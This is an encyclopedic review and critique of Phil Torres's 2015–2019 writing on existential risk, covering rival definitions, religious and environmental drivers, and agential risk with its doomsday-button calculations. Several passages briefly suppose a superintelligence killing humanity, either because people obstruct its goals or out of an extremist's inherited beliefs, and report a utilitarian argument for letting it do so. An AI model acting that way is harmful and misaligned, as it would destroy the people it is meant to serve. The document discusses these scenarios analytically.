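# Phil Torres's writing on existential risk, 2015 to 2019

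## Phil Torres and the study of existential risk in 2015

Émile P. Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, is an American philosopher and intellectual historian who works on human extinction. Torres is now a prominent critic of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Between 2015 and 2019, they published as Phil Torres and argued in two books, several journal papers and many popular essays that preventing human extinction should be among our highest moral priorities. They wrote about existential risks, which are possible events that would cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential. Existential risk studies is the academic field that examines such events and how to prevent them.

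Torres earned a degree in philosophy at the University of Maryland in 2007 and a master's in neuroscience at Brandeis in 2009, and also studied philosophy at Harvard. They didn't begin a doctorate until 2020, so they wrote independently for most of the period. The Humanist's author page described them as a freelance writer and an affiliate scholar at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. In a 2016 interview with INDY Week, a North Carolina newspaper, Torres traced their interest to an evangelical upbringing with much talk of the Rapture, and then to discovering that some academics gave similar warnings on scientific grounds.

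The main dates are:

- **January 2015:** the first of two IEET essays on defining and classifying existential risks. Torres had already written for the institute in December 2014.
- **October 2015:** the X-Risks Institute, which Torres founded to study advanced technology and religious belief together, as they explained in IEET's *Phil Torres Establishes X-Risks Institute* (2015).
- **February 2016:** *The End*, a book on religious and secular eschatology, that is, beliefs about the end of the world.
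- **August 2016:** a paper on "agential risk", Torres's term for the danger from whoever might use a destructive technology.
- **December 2016:** an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.
- **October 2017:** a second book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing*.
- **2018:** a paper on the dangers of colonising space.
- **2019:** a stay as visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

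### The field Torres joined

The philosopher John Leslie wrote one of the field's founding books, *The End of the World* (1996). It contains the most detailed defence of the "doomsday argument", which asks readers to reason as if they were a random sample of all the humans who will ever live. Between 60 and 100 billion people have lived so far. If the final total is 200 billion, we are near the middle of the sequence, but if it is 100 trillion, we are among the first thousandth, which would be a strange coincidence. Leslie concluded that we should raise our estimate of the probability that humanity will end early. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of the field up to 2020, researchers in the field have mostly accepted this style of argument and outsiders mostly have not.

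Beard and Torres date existential risk studies as a unified field to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier writers had mostly worried about particular disasters, such as nuclear war. Bostrom grouped disasters together by their effect on humanity's long-term prospects, which also brought in outcomes that people would survive. He set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and the Cambridge centre followed in 2012.

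The field's early ideas about those prospects came largely from transhumanism, the view that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits. One of the four kinds of existential disaster in Bostrom's 2002 paper, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. By this definition, a peaceful, unenhanced human world lasting millions of years could count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that our local supercluster of galaxies could support 10<sup>23</sup> biological humans per century, or 10<sup>38</sup> simulated ones. On the total utilitarian view, under which more happy lives always make for a better world, losing such a future would be far worse than any ordinary disaster.

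Transhumanists also had a practical reason to worry. The technologies they were counting on are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. Gene editing might slow ageing, but it might also help someone build a dangerous pathogen.

Beard and Torres call this transhumanist phase the first of three waves. The second is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. It brought money, new researchers and longtermism to the field from about 2009. In the third, researchers rely less on any single ethical theory and study how complex systems fail. Beard and Torres add that the waves overlap and that many scholars have moved between them.

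This history is partly Torres's own later account, and it places their papers on agential risk and on space in the third wave. Their writing from early 2015 is harder to place. It draws on first-wave ideas (Bostrom's definitions, posthumans, superintelligence), but in it Torres also asks whose idea of "potential" the field had adopted, a question that third-wave critics would press much harder.

### Two definitions and two counterexamples

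Torres raises that question in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), which IEET posted on 21 January. Torres begins by separating two meanings that writers on the subject had been using side by side.

Under Definition 1, which Bostrom gave in 2002, an existential risk is one whose outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life "or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Definition 2 is simpler and equates existential risk with the extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Torres found it on the Cambridge centre's website and in Bostrom's own looser phrases.

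Definition 2 has objective criteria, but Torres argues that Definition 1 is "thoroughly normative", because nobody can apply it without making value judgements. For example, if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees, someone would have to judge whether intelligent life had survived. People may also disagree about what counts as potential. A transhumanist may measure it by growth and the achievement of posthumanity, while an anarcho-primitivist may think life will reach its full potential only when people go back to hunting and gathering. Torres thinks no fact could settle such a dispute. They also think "permanently" is too strong a word, since it would exclude a collapse that left civilisation in ruins for a billion years before it recovered.

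Torres then gives a counterexample to each definition. In the one against Definition 2, natural selection turns humans over millions of years into a new species, which Torres names *Gedanken experimentus*. Its members are wiser, fitter and more altruistic than we are, and they know how to keep their most dangerous inventions from doing harm. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so under Definition 2 an existential catastrophe has taken place, although hardly anyone would regret the result. Torres calls this the Problem of Good Extinction. It is especially awkward for transhumanists, who aim to replace present-day humanity with something better. Definition 1 avoids the problem, because intelligent life has carried on and lost nothing.

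The case against Definition 1, called the Problem of Bad Extinction, is more elaborate. In it, engineers upload a human mind to a supercomputer, where it runs far faster than a brain and makes many copies of itself. The copies repeatedly improve themselves to build a superintelligence, a machine mind far more capable than humans in nearly every field. The original mind belonged to a religious extremist, and its descendants keep the extremist's beliefs. Torres defends this step with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The new beings kill all humans, then settle the cosmos and prosper. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and fully realised its technological potential, so no existential catastrophe has happened under Definition 1.

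The good-extinction case is convincing, but the bad-extinction case works only if one accepts the transhumanist measure of potential, a premise that Torres puts in a footnote. Someone who thinks a galaxy of fanatics is a poor use of the future can reply that the potential has been lost after all. Bostrom's work allows for that reply. His 2002 list of disasters includes posthuman futures that realise only a tiny part of what is desirable, and by 2013 he was defining existential risk by the loss of potential for "desirable future development". The example is therefore a stronger objection to measuring potential by growth and technology than to Definition 1.

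One could also accept the result and deny that the extinction is bad. Torres had come close to this view seven weeks earlier. *When Mass Suicide Might be Morally Right* (Torres, 2014) assumes that the right act is the one that maximises happiness, and that a single superintelligence could feel more happiness than all humans put together. On these assumptions, if such a being enjoyed turning people into paperclips, the moral course might be to let it. The January essay mentions this argument in passing. Whether the second extinction is "bad" therefore depends on which ethical theory one accepts, and Torres had not settled on one.

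### Scope in space and time

Torres also objected to the chart Bostrom used to sort risks. One axis showed intensity, and the other showed scope, which ran from personal through local and global to "transgenerational". Torres pointed out that the first three categories describe how far an event reaches in space, while the last describes how far it reaches in time, and that any reach in space can occur with any reach in time. They proposed asking how many people an event affects at a given moment and how many it affects over a stretch of history. They sorted their examples as follows.

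| Event | Reach in space | Reach in time | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivable cancer from a mutation in body cells | Personal | One generation | Endurable |
| Survivable mutation that children inherit | Personal | Many generations | Endurable |
| Superstorm Sandy in New York | Local | One generation | Endurable |
| Bombing of Hiroshima | Local | Many generations | Endurable |
| Ageing | Global | One generation | Terminal |
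| Runaway greenhouse effect | Global | Many generations | Terminal |

The change is modest but sound, as the ageing row shows. Ageing kills everyone alive but does not end the species, so it was hard to place on Bostrom's chart. When spatial and temporal scope are separated, an existential risk is a catastrophe that is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.

On 5 February 2015, Torres developed the scheme in *A New Typology of Risks* and broadened their definition of "existential risk". They had first wanted to reserve the term for events that leave no survivors, but now accepted that it also covers some survivable disasters, such as a permanent global tyranny. Such a regime could prevent worthwhile future lives as thoroughly as extinction would, and nobody would be able to learn from the mistake and try again.

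### Definition 3 and the meaning of "we"

Clarifying scope does not resolve the two counterexamples, because both concern who has to be harmed. Torres thought Definition 1 included too many kinds of being and Definition 2 too few. Definition 3 therefore specifies the group as "either our current population or any future population that we care about". By this definition, the arrival of *Gedanken experimentus* is not a catastrophe, because we would be glad to become that species. It is a catastrophe if extremist machines wipe out our lineage, however well the machines do afterwards, because we do not want that to happen. Torres offered the definition tentatively, as a starting point for discussion.

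Definition 3 gives the intended answer in both cases, but only for readers who share Torres's reactions. The essay never explains who "we" are. If the word means everyone now alive, "we" disagree, and the definition contains no rule for combining our views. If it means whoever is using the term, the extremist in the story can correctly say that no existential catastrophe has occurred, since the population the extremist cares about is thriving. Torres had objected that no fact could settle what "potential" means, and the same objection applies to "care about". Definition 3 does at least make the value judgement explicit, whereas Definition 1 leaves it implicit in a neutral-sounding word.

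Definition 3 would also exclude a plague that killed everybody in 3001 if people today cared about their grandchildren but were indifferent to anyone born after the year 3000. Yet concern for distant generations is much of the reason the field exists. Torres partly anticipated this problem and added in a footnote that the definition should also cover populations we would care about if we knew of them. This helps when people are indifferent because they don't know the facts, but not when they know them and remain indifferent.

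In the same year, two Oxford researchers proposed a different definition. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. This definition makes it easier to classify their example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity a slight chance of escape, which is a hard case under Bostrom's definition because the loss may not be permanent. If a free future is worth 100 units, a future under the regime is worth 5, and the chance of escape is 1%, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. If a free future was almost certain before the takeover, about 94% of the expected value has been lost, whether or not humanity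 later escapes. The same reasoning settles Torres's case of a civilisation that lies in ruins for a billion years.

This treats uncertainty better than Definition 3 does, but it still depends on values. Cotton-Barratt and Ord explain "value" as whatever "we care about and want in the world", which is nearly Torres's phrase. Good extinction causes no loss of expected value if the successors' lives are worth as much as ours would have been. The verdict on bad extinction still depends on how much one values the machines' lives.

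In a more careful treatment of the options, *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) rejects Definition 2 for much the same reason as Torres: the disappearance of the species is not in itself what we should fear. Convergence Analysis notes in *Are existential risks just about humanity* that Ord, in his earlier book *The Precipice*, likewise does not mean "humanity" to exclude our successors. Greaves differs from Torres on bad extinction. She argues that if another kind of being replaced us as the dominant species, this need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the newcomers have the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. By that standard, a takeover by Torres's extremist machines would clearly be a catastrophe only if the machines were unhappy or unable to feel anything. Torres wanted it to count as one even if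 the machines had a higher moral status than ours. The two definitions reflect a disagreement about whether the survival of our own lineage matters for its own sake.

Greaves prefers a version of the expected-value definition. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

EV − EV(C) > α × (EV − EV(X))

EV is the expected value of the future as things stand, EV(C) is what it would be if C happened, and X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. α is a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%, so C must destroy most of the expected value that extinction would destroy. Greaves would calculate EV(C) from what C would cause and leave out what it would merely reveal. Otherwise, people learning that their dictatorship was permanent would count as a second catastrophe, even though the damage was done years before.

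The probabilities in this formula depend on the evaluator's evidence, and Greaves accepts that the label "existential catastrophe" is relative to the evaluator to that extent. This is milder than relativity to the evaluator's values, since people can pool their evidence and often come to agree. She finds that a definition can only change what people with different values disagree about. If the definition is descriptive, such as one based on extinction, they can agree on which events qualify and then argue about how bad those events would be. If it is evaluative, they agree that any qualifying event is terrible but argue about which events qualify. Greaves does not think either kind is clearly better. Suppose that everyone alive chose to upload their minds and let the biological species die out. A transhumanist and an anarcho-primitivist who both used Definition 2 would agree that this was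 an existential catastrophe, though the transhumanist would welcome it. If they both used Definition 3, they would disagree about whether it was an existential catastrophe.

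## The argument that religion and environmental damage raise the risk

In the autumn of 2015 Torres turned from defining existential risk to asking why it might be growing. They set out an answer in the essay announcing the X-Risks Institute, which IEET published that October, and developed it in *The End* the following February. The argument has five steps:

1. Biotechnology, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and robotics are becoming more powerful and also easier to obtain. Smaller and smaller groups, and eventually single people, will be able to wreck a civilisation.
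2. Religion will not fade away in the meantime. By 2050 more than 60% of people will be Christian or Muslim.
3. Some believers think God wants them to bring about the end of the world themselves. Torres called this "applied eschatology".
4. Other believers ignore real dangers, because their scriptures leave no room for human extinction.
5. As destructive technology spreads through a largely religious world, a deliberate catastrophe becomes more likely, and so does one that people could have prevented but didn't.

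Torres's example of the fourth step is John Shimkus, a Republican congressman who dismissed the dangers of global warming by quoting God's promise to Noah that no flood would again destroy the Earth. In the Christian and Islamic accounts of the last days, a righteous minority survives to live in a remade world. Torres points out that existential risk studies has no subject matter for anyone who takes these accounts literally.

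The same doctrine weakens the third step. People who try to start Armageddon usually expect the faithful to survive it, so they are not aiming at extinction. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, believed its members would survive the world war it expected. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, concedes that no notable group has yet set out to kill everyone including itself. The danger is that a group that expects its members to survive could be wrong.

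### *The End* and new atheism

Most of the book's fourteen chapters survey secular hazards, both natural (supervolcanoes, asteroids) and artificial (nuclear war, nanotechnology, superintelligence). Two chapters retell the end-times narratives of Christianity and Islam, and Torres then asks how believing these stories affects people's decisions. The fullest account of the contents is *The End, by Phil Torres*, a post by the geologist Callan Bentley on the blog Mountain Beltway. According to Bentley, Torres also discusses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations, and suggests that they may all have died out when they developed powerful new technologies but kept old beliefs.

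Torres hoped to bring existential risk studies together with new atheism, the movement of writers such as Sam Harris who argue that religious faith is both false and harmful. In *The End was near, and now it's here!*, a Debunking Christianity post written for the book's publication day, Torres wrote that the new atheists' case was "far more compelling" than they had realised, because they had not considered what believers might do with future technology. The book's "number one goal" was to get the two groups to talk. Torres also wanted to eliminate faith-based beliefs, which the post calls "more important than ever".

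Torres's remedies came from transhumanism. In an interview with Gilliland and Ivanova in *Existential Risks to Humanity*, Torres doubted that education alone would cure people of dangerous delusions and named three larger options: settling other planets, taking guidance from a superintelligence, and redesigning the human brain to make it more rational. Two years later, Torres published a paper on the dangers of settling other planets. The October 2015 essay contains a hint of their later criticism. In it, Torres noted that some observers regarded transhumanism as a quasi-religion with its own "techno-rapture", but only as one item in a long list of questions for the institute to explore.

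Torres broke with the new atheists, the book's intended allies, in a July 2017 Salon essay that accused the movement's leading figures of sliding towards the alt-right. The dispute was over their politics and conduct, and it did not require Torres to give up the claim that apocalyptic belief is dangerous.

Much of the early praise for *The End* came from promotional endorsements. IEET's *Phil Torres publishes book on Existential Risks* (2016) quotes Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of Skeptic magazine, who called the book a "chilling reality check on over-optimism". It also quotes James Hughes, IEET's executive director, who thought Torres had made an "enormous contribution" by relating religious eschatology to the scientific study of catastrophe. Russell Blackford, who wrote the book's foreword, was an IEET fellow.

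The reviews were also favourable, but there were fewer. Bentley recommended the book warmly, though he knew Torres and had invited them to speak to his students. Anna Call's review of *The End*, in the trade magazine Foreword Reviews, is more independent. Call found the book thoroughly researched and free of sensationalism, but thought the research supported its factual claims better than "its opinions on religious activity".

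### How many believers there are and what they expect

The 60% figure comes from Pew Research Center's *The Future of World Religions*, published in April 2015. Pew projected that between 2010 and 2050 Christians would remain at 31% of the world's population, while Muslims would rise from 23% to 30%, mainly because they are younger and have more children. People with no religious affiliation would fall from 16% to 13%. Pew warned that these projections depended on current trends continuing.

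Torres reported the projection correctly but also wrote, in the present tense, that the world "is becoming more religious". Later data suggest the opposite. Pew Research Center's *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (2025) found that the unaffiliated share of the world's population rose from 23.3% to 24.2% over the decade, largely because people left Christianity. The Muslim share grew by 1.8 percentage points and the Christian share fell by the same amount, so their combined share stayed at about 54%.

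These figures are an imperfect test of the 2015 projection because Pew changed its method for China in the meantime, as *Pew Revises Method for Measuring Religion in China* (Liu, 2025) reported. Pew now counts 1.3 billion unaffiliated people in China alone, more than the 1.1 billion it originally counted worldwide for 2010. The unaffiliated are also still older and have fewer children than most religious groups, so Torres may still be right about 2050.

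The argument depends less on growth in the number of extremists than Torres supposed. In *Agential Risks* they reasoned that if extremists remain a fixed share of believers, their absolute number will go through a "growth spurt". On Pew's 2015 projection, the number of Christians and Muslims would rise from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion in forty years, which would mean 50% more extremists. That increase matters much less than whether any of them can obtain a weapon capable of ending civilisation. If such weapons become available to individuals, there are already too many extremists today, and if they don't, a 50% rise changes little.

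Torres also cited polls on how soon believers expect the end. Pew Research Center's *Jesus Christ's Return to Earth* (2010) reported that 41% of Americans thought Jesus would return by 2050 (23% "definitely" and 18% "probably"), while 46% thought he would not. One in five people with no religion also expected the return, which suggests that many respondents did not answer with the "unshakable firmness of faith" that Torres attributed to apocalyptic believers.

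The wording of the question makes a large difference. In 2022 Pew first asked Americans whether Jesus would return, and then asked those who said yes whether it would happen in their lifetime. Pew reported that only 10% of all adults said it definitely or probably would, and another 27% were not sure. "In my lifetime" is a shorter period than "by 2050" for many older people, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

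For Muslims, Torres used a 2012 survey about the Mahdi, the figure who in Islamic tradition will appear shortly before the Day of Judgment. The shares expecting him in their lifetime were 83% in Afghanistan, 72% in Iraq, 68% in Turkey and 67% in Tunisia. These numbers are accurate, but they are the four highest. Pew Research Center's *New Pew Forum Report Describes Unity and Diversity of Islam* shows that at least half of Muslims expected the Mahdi in their lifetime in only nine of the 23 countries where interviewers asked the question.

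Torres concluded from such figures that by 2050 "literally billions" of people would believe that Armageddon was close. One can reach this result by applying the American 41% to 2.9 billion Christians and about 42% to 2.8 billion Muslims, which gives 1.2 billion people in each group. The 42% is the writer Timothy Furnish's average for the 23 countries in the Mahdi survey. Both extrapolations are doubtful. Americans are a poor sample of the world's Christians, and Barth's Notes' *Pew Forum Notes Belief in the Mahdi, Prompts Fears of Violence* (2012) objected to Furnish's own extrapolation because Pew had reported a separate percentage for each country, without using their total populations. Using the 10% from 2022 for Christians lowers the total to about 1.5 billion.

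### What apocalyptic belief predicts about violence

Even an accurate count of believers would not show how many of them are dangerous. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) noted that many of the groups awaiting the year 2000 expected it to bring peaceful and harmonious change. Few American clergy seem to favour trying to force the end times. The Baptist Paper's *2 in 5 Americans agree we are living in the end times* cites a 2019 survey in which 12% of Protestant pastors thought that supporting geopolitical changes mentioned in the Bible could hasten Jesus's return, while 41% thought Christians could hasten it by spreading the gospel.

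Catherine Wessinger, a historian of religion, has spent decades studying why some of these movements turn violent. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, defines millennialism as belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation. She stresses that many such movements do no harm, and sorts the cases that involve violence into three groups:

- Revolutionary movements use violence to bring about the new order. She includes al-Qaeda and the Islamic State.
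- Fragile groups turn to violence when internal stress and outside pressure threaten the goal that matters most to them, as at Jonestown in 1978.
- Assaulted groups are attacked by outsiders who see them as a threat.

A group can move between these categories. The Branch Davidians, a Christian sect in Waco, Texas, were an assaulted group when federal agents raided their home in February 1993. Over the next seven weeks the FBI cut off their electricity and blasted noise at them at night, which in Wessinger's view strengthened their faith in their leader, David Koresh. She thinks the group became a fragile one when agents attacked with tanks and tear gas in April, and that it may have set the fire that destroyed it. Seventy-six people died that day. The group's beliefs mattered, since its prophets had foretold a baptism by fire, but the authorities' behavior mattered too.

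This supports Torres's call for researchers to learn what apocalyptic groups believe, since Wessinger agrees that doctrine affects what a group does under pressure. In their most specific forecast, Torres drew on the historian David Cook to predict a surge of apocalyptic feeling in the Muslim world around 2076, roughly the year 1500 in the Islamic calendar. The year 1400 fell in 1979, when the Iranian Revolution took place and insurgents who claimed to have the Mahdi with them seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca.

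Wessinger's evidence gives less support to the idea that religious faith is the root of the problem. The deadliest millennial movements in her survey were largely secular. Her revolutionary millennial movements include Nazism, the Khmer Rouge, under whom about two million people died, and Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million starved. Like the religious movements, they divided the world into the chosen and their enemies, and believed that killing the enemies would bring a perfect society. Eliminating faith, as Torres recommended, would not prevent political movements from adopting the same beliefs.

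The fourth step, that some believers neglect real dangers, has better support. Billet and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, surveyed 1,409 Americans and found that about a third expected the world to end in their lifetime. According to UBC Psychology's summary of the research, *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support preventive measures against global threats. Those who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action. These are correlations between survey answers, but they fit the Shimkus example well. They also show that people who believe in a coming apocalypse can be more or less willing to act against global threats, depending on who they think will cause it.

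### Climate change and biodiversity loss as "context risks"

The second half of Torres's case concerns the environment. In *Agential Risks* they called climate change and biodiversity loss "context risks", meaning that their most important effect is to make other dangers worse. Droughts, food shortages and mass migration would increase conflict between and within states. Governments in such a world would be less able to contain a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. In an essay adapted from the book for Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Torres went further and ranked climate change as more urgent than nuclear weapons, because it affects how likely people are to use them.

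Torres linked this to religion through the sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who argued that people tend to see a crisis as a cosmic struggle when it threatens their identity, when they find losing that identity unthinkable, and when they can see no ordinary way out. Environmental collapse could produce all three. Many scriptures also list floods, famines and disease among the signs of the end, so believers might take a worsening climate as confirmation that the end is near and welcome it.

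Torres's main real-world example was Syria. They cited a 2015 paper by Colin Kelley and colleagues as showing a "straight line of causation" from climate change to the drought of 2007 to 2010 and then to the civil war that began in 2011. The Islamic State grew strong in that war. Kelley and colleagues had more cautiously called the drought a contributing factor. In 2017 Jan Selby and colleagues disputed even that in the journal *Political Geography*. They found no clear evidence that human-caused warming was behind the drought, argued that it had displaced far fewer people than others had claimed, and saw no solid evidence that those migrants helped to start the war. Without Syria, the mechanism Torres describes is still plausible but lacks a clear example.

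A second support is the claim that the world's wild vertebrates declined by 52% between 1970 and 2010. Torres wrote that their total population "really did halve", which misreads the source. The figure comes from the Living Planet Index, which the conservation group WWF publishes with the Zoological Society of London. The index averages the proportional changes in the populations that scientists monitor, and it does not count animals. Suppose, in a simplified version, that it covered 100 frogs and 10,000 sparrows. If the frogs fell to 23 and the sparrows stayed the same, the index would be the geometric mean of the two changes:

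√(0.23 × 1) ≈ 0.48

This is a fall of 52%, although the total number of animals would have dropped by less than 1%. The index is still evidence of serious decline in many populations, but it doesn't show that half of all vertebrates have disappeared.

Some writers doubt that ecological damage could threaten humanity's survival. EcoResilience Initiative's *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk* starts from an estimate that each essential ecosystem service, such as pollination, needs between 1 and 20 species. Multiplying by the number of distinct biomes gives a total of 5,000 to 100,000 needed species, at most about 1% of those now alive. The author admits the estimate is rough, but also points out that local destruction has not spread as theories of cascading collapse would suggest. Areas devastated by volcanic eruptions or by the herbicide Agent Orange tended to recover within 40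 to 80 years.

This is a good answer to the most dramatic passage in the Common Dreams essay, where Torres warns that civilisation is "doomed" if the environment implodes. It is a weaker answer to the idea of a context risk, because countries can go to war over water or farmland long before species run out. The initiative also calls ecological damage a small risk factor, but it bases this on species counts and death tolls, not on evidence about how wars start.

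Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, take a position between the two. They call the probability of an environmental apocalypse "vanishingly small", but think that the most serious risks come from feedback loops and from stresses that multiply one another. Torres has a similar view of how the danger works but thinks it is larger. Its size matters because ranking climate change ahead of nuclear weapons, as Torres does, requires showing that cutting emissions would reduce the chance of nuclear war by more than arms control or better safeguards would. Torres supports the ranking mainly with thought experiments, such as asking whether wars are more likely in a world with megadroughts or without them. They clearly are more likely with megadroughts, but the thought experiment doesn't show by how much.

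### The 50% estimate

Near the end of the October 2015 essay, Torres puts the probability of "annihilation this century" at around 50% and attributes the same estimate to Martin Rees, the British astronomer who co-founded the Cambridge centre. Rees's well-known estimate, in *Our Final Century* (2003), was that our present civilisation had no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving to 2100. But a civilisation can collapse and leave hundreds of millions of people alive, and their descendants might rebuild it. Torres's own classification from earlier in 2015 would not count such a collapse as terminal. Someone could accept Rees's odds and still think human extinction very unlikely, so his estimate doesn't support Torres's figure. Torres also gives no calculation for the figure and no probability for any of the steps leading up to it.

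## Who might destroy the world, on purpose or by accident

Apocalyptic believers were only one of the groups that worried Torres. In *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology* (2016), which IEET posted that February, Torres complained that researchers had written a great deal about dangerous technologies and very little about who might use them. The idea of agential risk became Torres's main contribution to the field. They developed it in the August 2016 journal paper, then presented it to a wider audience in *Who would destroy the world?* (2016), the December essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

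In the August paper, Torres counts anything that can choose its own actions as an agent, whatever it is made of. A tool is any technology that helps an agent reach its goals. A catastrophe needs both, and Torres calls the combination an "agent-tool coupling". The *Bulletin* essay illustrates this with two worlds. World A contains many weapons that could destroy everything, and almost everyone has access to them, but its people are pacifists. World B contains only one such weapon, and a quarter of the population has access to it, but its people are psychopaths. World A therefore looks safer, even though it has more weapons and more people can use them.

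The example shows that the risk depends on agents as well as tools, but it doesn't settle whether researchers should study agents or tools. Torres admits that people have changed little in 30,000 years, while technology has changed enormously. If a few people will always want to do terrible harm, the spread of technology largely determines how the risk changes over time. Torres replies that studying agents can still suggest new ways to reduce the risk, so much of the framework's value depends on the remedies it produces.

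### The doomsday button

Torres divides agential risks into "terror", where someone means to cause the catastrophe, and "error", where someone causes it by accident. They also distinguish extinction risks from "stagnation risks", in which people survive but live in severe, permanent deprivation. To find out who might commit the worst kind of terror, Torres imagines a future in which everyone on Earth has a "doomsday button", and asks who would deliberately press it.

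Anyone who pressed a doomsday button to cause human extinction would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead too. Most terrorists and governments don't meet both conditions because their goals require people to be alive. The Irish Republican Army could not have won Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity, and North Korea's leaders need a population to rule. Even suicide bombers usually die so that their group can survive.

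Torres concedes that no notable group, including Aum Shinrikyo, has combined suicide with killing everyone. In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, an American UFO cult, killed themselves but left everyone else alone. Torres thinks a future sect could combine the two, which is possible but speculative.

Stagnation requires a less extreme motive, since someone could try to cripple civilisation without wanting to kill anybody. The August paper lists five types of agent that might cause one outcome or the other:

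- A superintelligence might destroy humanity out of malice or, more probably, because people stood between it and its goals.
- Idiosyncratic actors have private grievances. Torres's examples are the two teenagers behind the 1999 Columbine school shooting and Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who demolished buildings in his town with an armoured bulldozer after a zoning dispute. Torres suspects that this type has the most potential members.
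- Ecoterrorists might want to remove humans for the sake of other species. Some, such as Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", would rather destroy industrial civilisation and leave people alive.
- Religious terrorists may believe that the world must be destroyed in order to be saved.
- Rogue states have little reason to want extinction, but one that took over the whole world could impose a permanent tyranny.

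The list changed from one publication to the next. The February essay has only the first four types. The *Bulletin* essay drops rogue states and adds negative utilitarians, who believe they should minimise suffering. In 2018 Torres published two more papers on the subject. The one in *Aggression and Violent Behavior* describes real people who had wished for the end of humanity or civilisation. Torres also added hostile extraterrestrials to the list of hypothetical agents.

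Torres also had trouble deciding where particular groups belonged. In August they cited the Islamic State as a movement that had advocated "something along the lines of omnicide", the killing of everyone. In December they cited it as a group that would not use weapons of total destruction, because doing so would ruin its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. The December reading fits the button test better. It also weakens the claim that religious terrorists differ in kind from political ones, since the same organisation can have both apocalyptic beliefs and territory to defend.

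### From motives to actions

Torres included negative utilitarians because of an objection the philosopher R. N. Smart raised in 1958. Smart argued that their theory seems to require destroying humanity, since nobody can suffer if nobody exists. Torres predicted that someone might act on the theory once the means became available. Such people would be unusual because they would be motivated by something like compassion.

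One reason to doubt the forecast is that killing only humans would leave every other animal suffering, which is not what the theory demands. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, knew of no violent group that had adopted negative utilitarianism as its platform. The nearest case since then is probably the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 and who objected to bringing people into existence. Torres also argued in 2014 that classical utilitarianism might require humans to let a sufficiently happy superintelligence kill them. By that reasoning classical utilitarians belong on the list too, but the *Bulletin* essay doesn't include them.

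The button test relies on guesses about what people would have done. Torres thinks the Columbine killers would plausibly have pressed the button, as would James Lee, who took hostages at the Discovery Channel's building in 2010 and wanted people to stop having children. But Lee also demanded new programmes about saving the planet, which makes sense only if there is an audience to persuade. Some residents of Heemeyer's town said he had tried not to hurt anyone. A button also removes most of what stops people in practice, such as years of preparation and the time to change their minds.

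Kallenborn and Ackerman, who study terrorism, accept the premise that some people want to exterminate humanity, and think it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people do. However, this is much harder for one person to do than for a group, and the members of a group usually need a shared ideology that justifies it, which few ideologies do. They conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

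They also identify a danger that the button test misses. A group with ordinary weapons could sabotage an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. This would threaten humanity only if the group struck at exactly the wrong moment.

### How likely is a fatal accident?

Torres thought that error might prove more dangerous than terror, because many more people could make a fatal mistake than would want to destroy the world. The *Bulletin* essay supports this with a calculation. Suppose that 500 people in a world of 10 billion have a doomsday button, and that each has a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by accident. Each person then has a 99% chance of getting through the decade safely, and the probability that at least one of them fails is

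1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup> ≈ 99.3%

The arithmetic is correct, but the result is sensitive to the inputs. The probability falls to about 39% if only 50 people have a button, or if 500 people do but each has a 0.1% chance of an accident. It depends roughly on the expected number of accidents, which is the number of people multiplied by the chance for each. That number is five per decade in Torres's example and half an accident per decade in the other two. Even a risk of 39% per decade still reaches 99.3% over a century.

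The formula also assumes that the accidents are independent. If the same hidden fault affected every button, so that either all of them went off or none did, the probability would be 1%. Real cases would fall between these two extremes. People might also tighten their safety rules after a near miss.

The most doubtful assumption is that one accident is enough to end civilisation. Torres points to false alarms that nearly caused a nuclear war and to mistakes in laboratories, but the world survived all of these. One example also seems to be wrong. Torres writes that the 2009 swine flu outbreak may have come from a laboratory accident, but the article they cite in the August paper, by Shanta Zimmer and Donald Burke, suggests this about the 1977 return of an older flu strain. The calculation is best read as a warning about what would happen if doomsday buttons existed and hundreds of people had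 them.

This warning is strong enough to undermine the two-worlds example. Almost everyone in world A has access to a weapon that could destroy everything, so even a tiny chance of error per person would make disaster nearly certain. The pacifists might well be in more danger than the psychopaths. Torres partly recognises this later in the essay, noting that good character does not seem to prevent accidents.

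### Superintelligence as an agent

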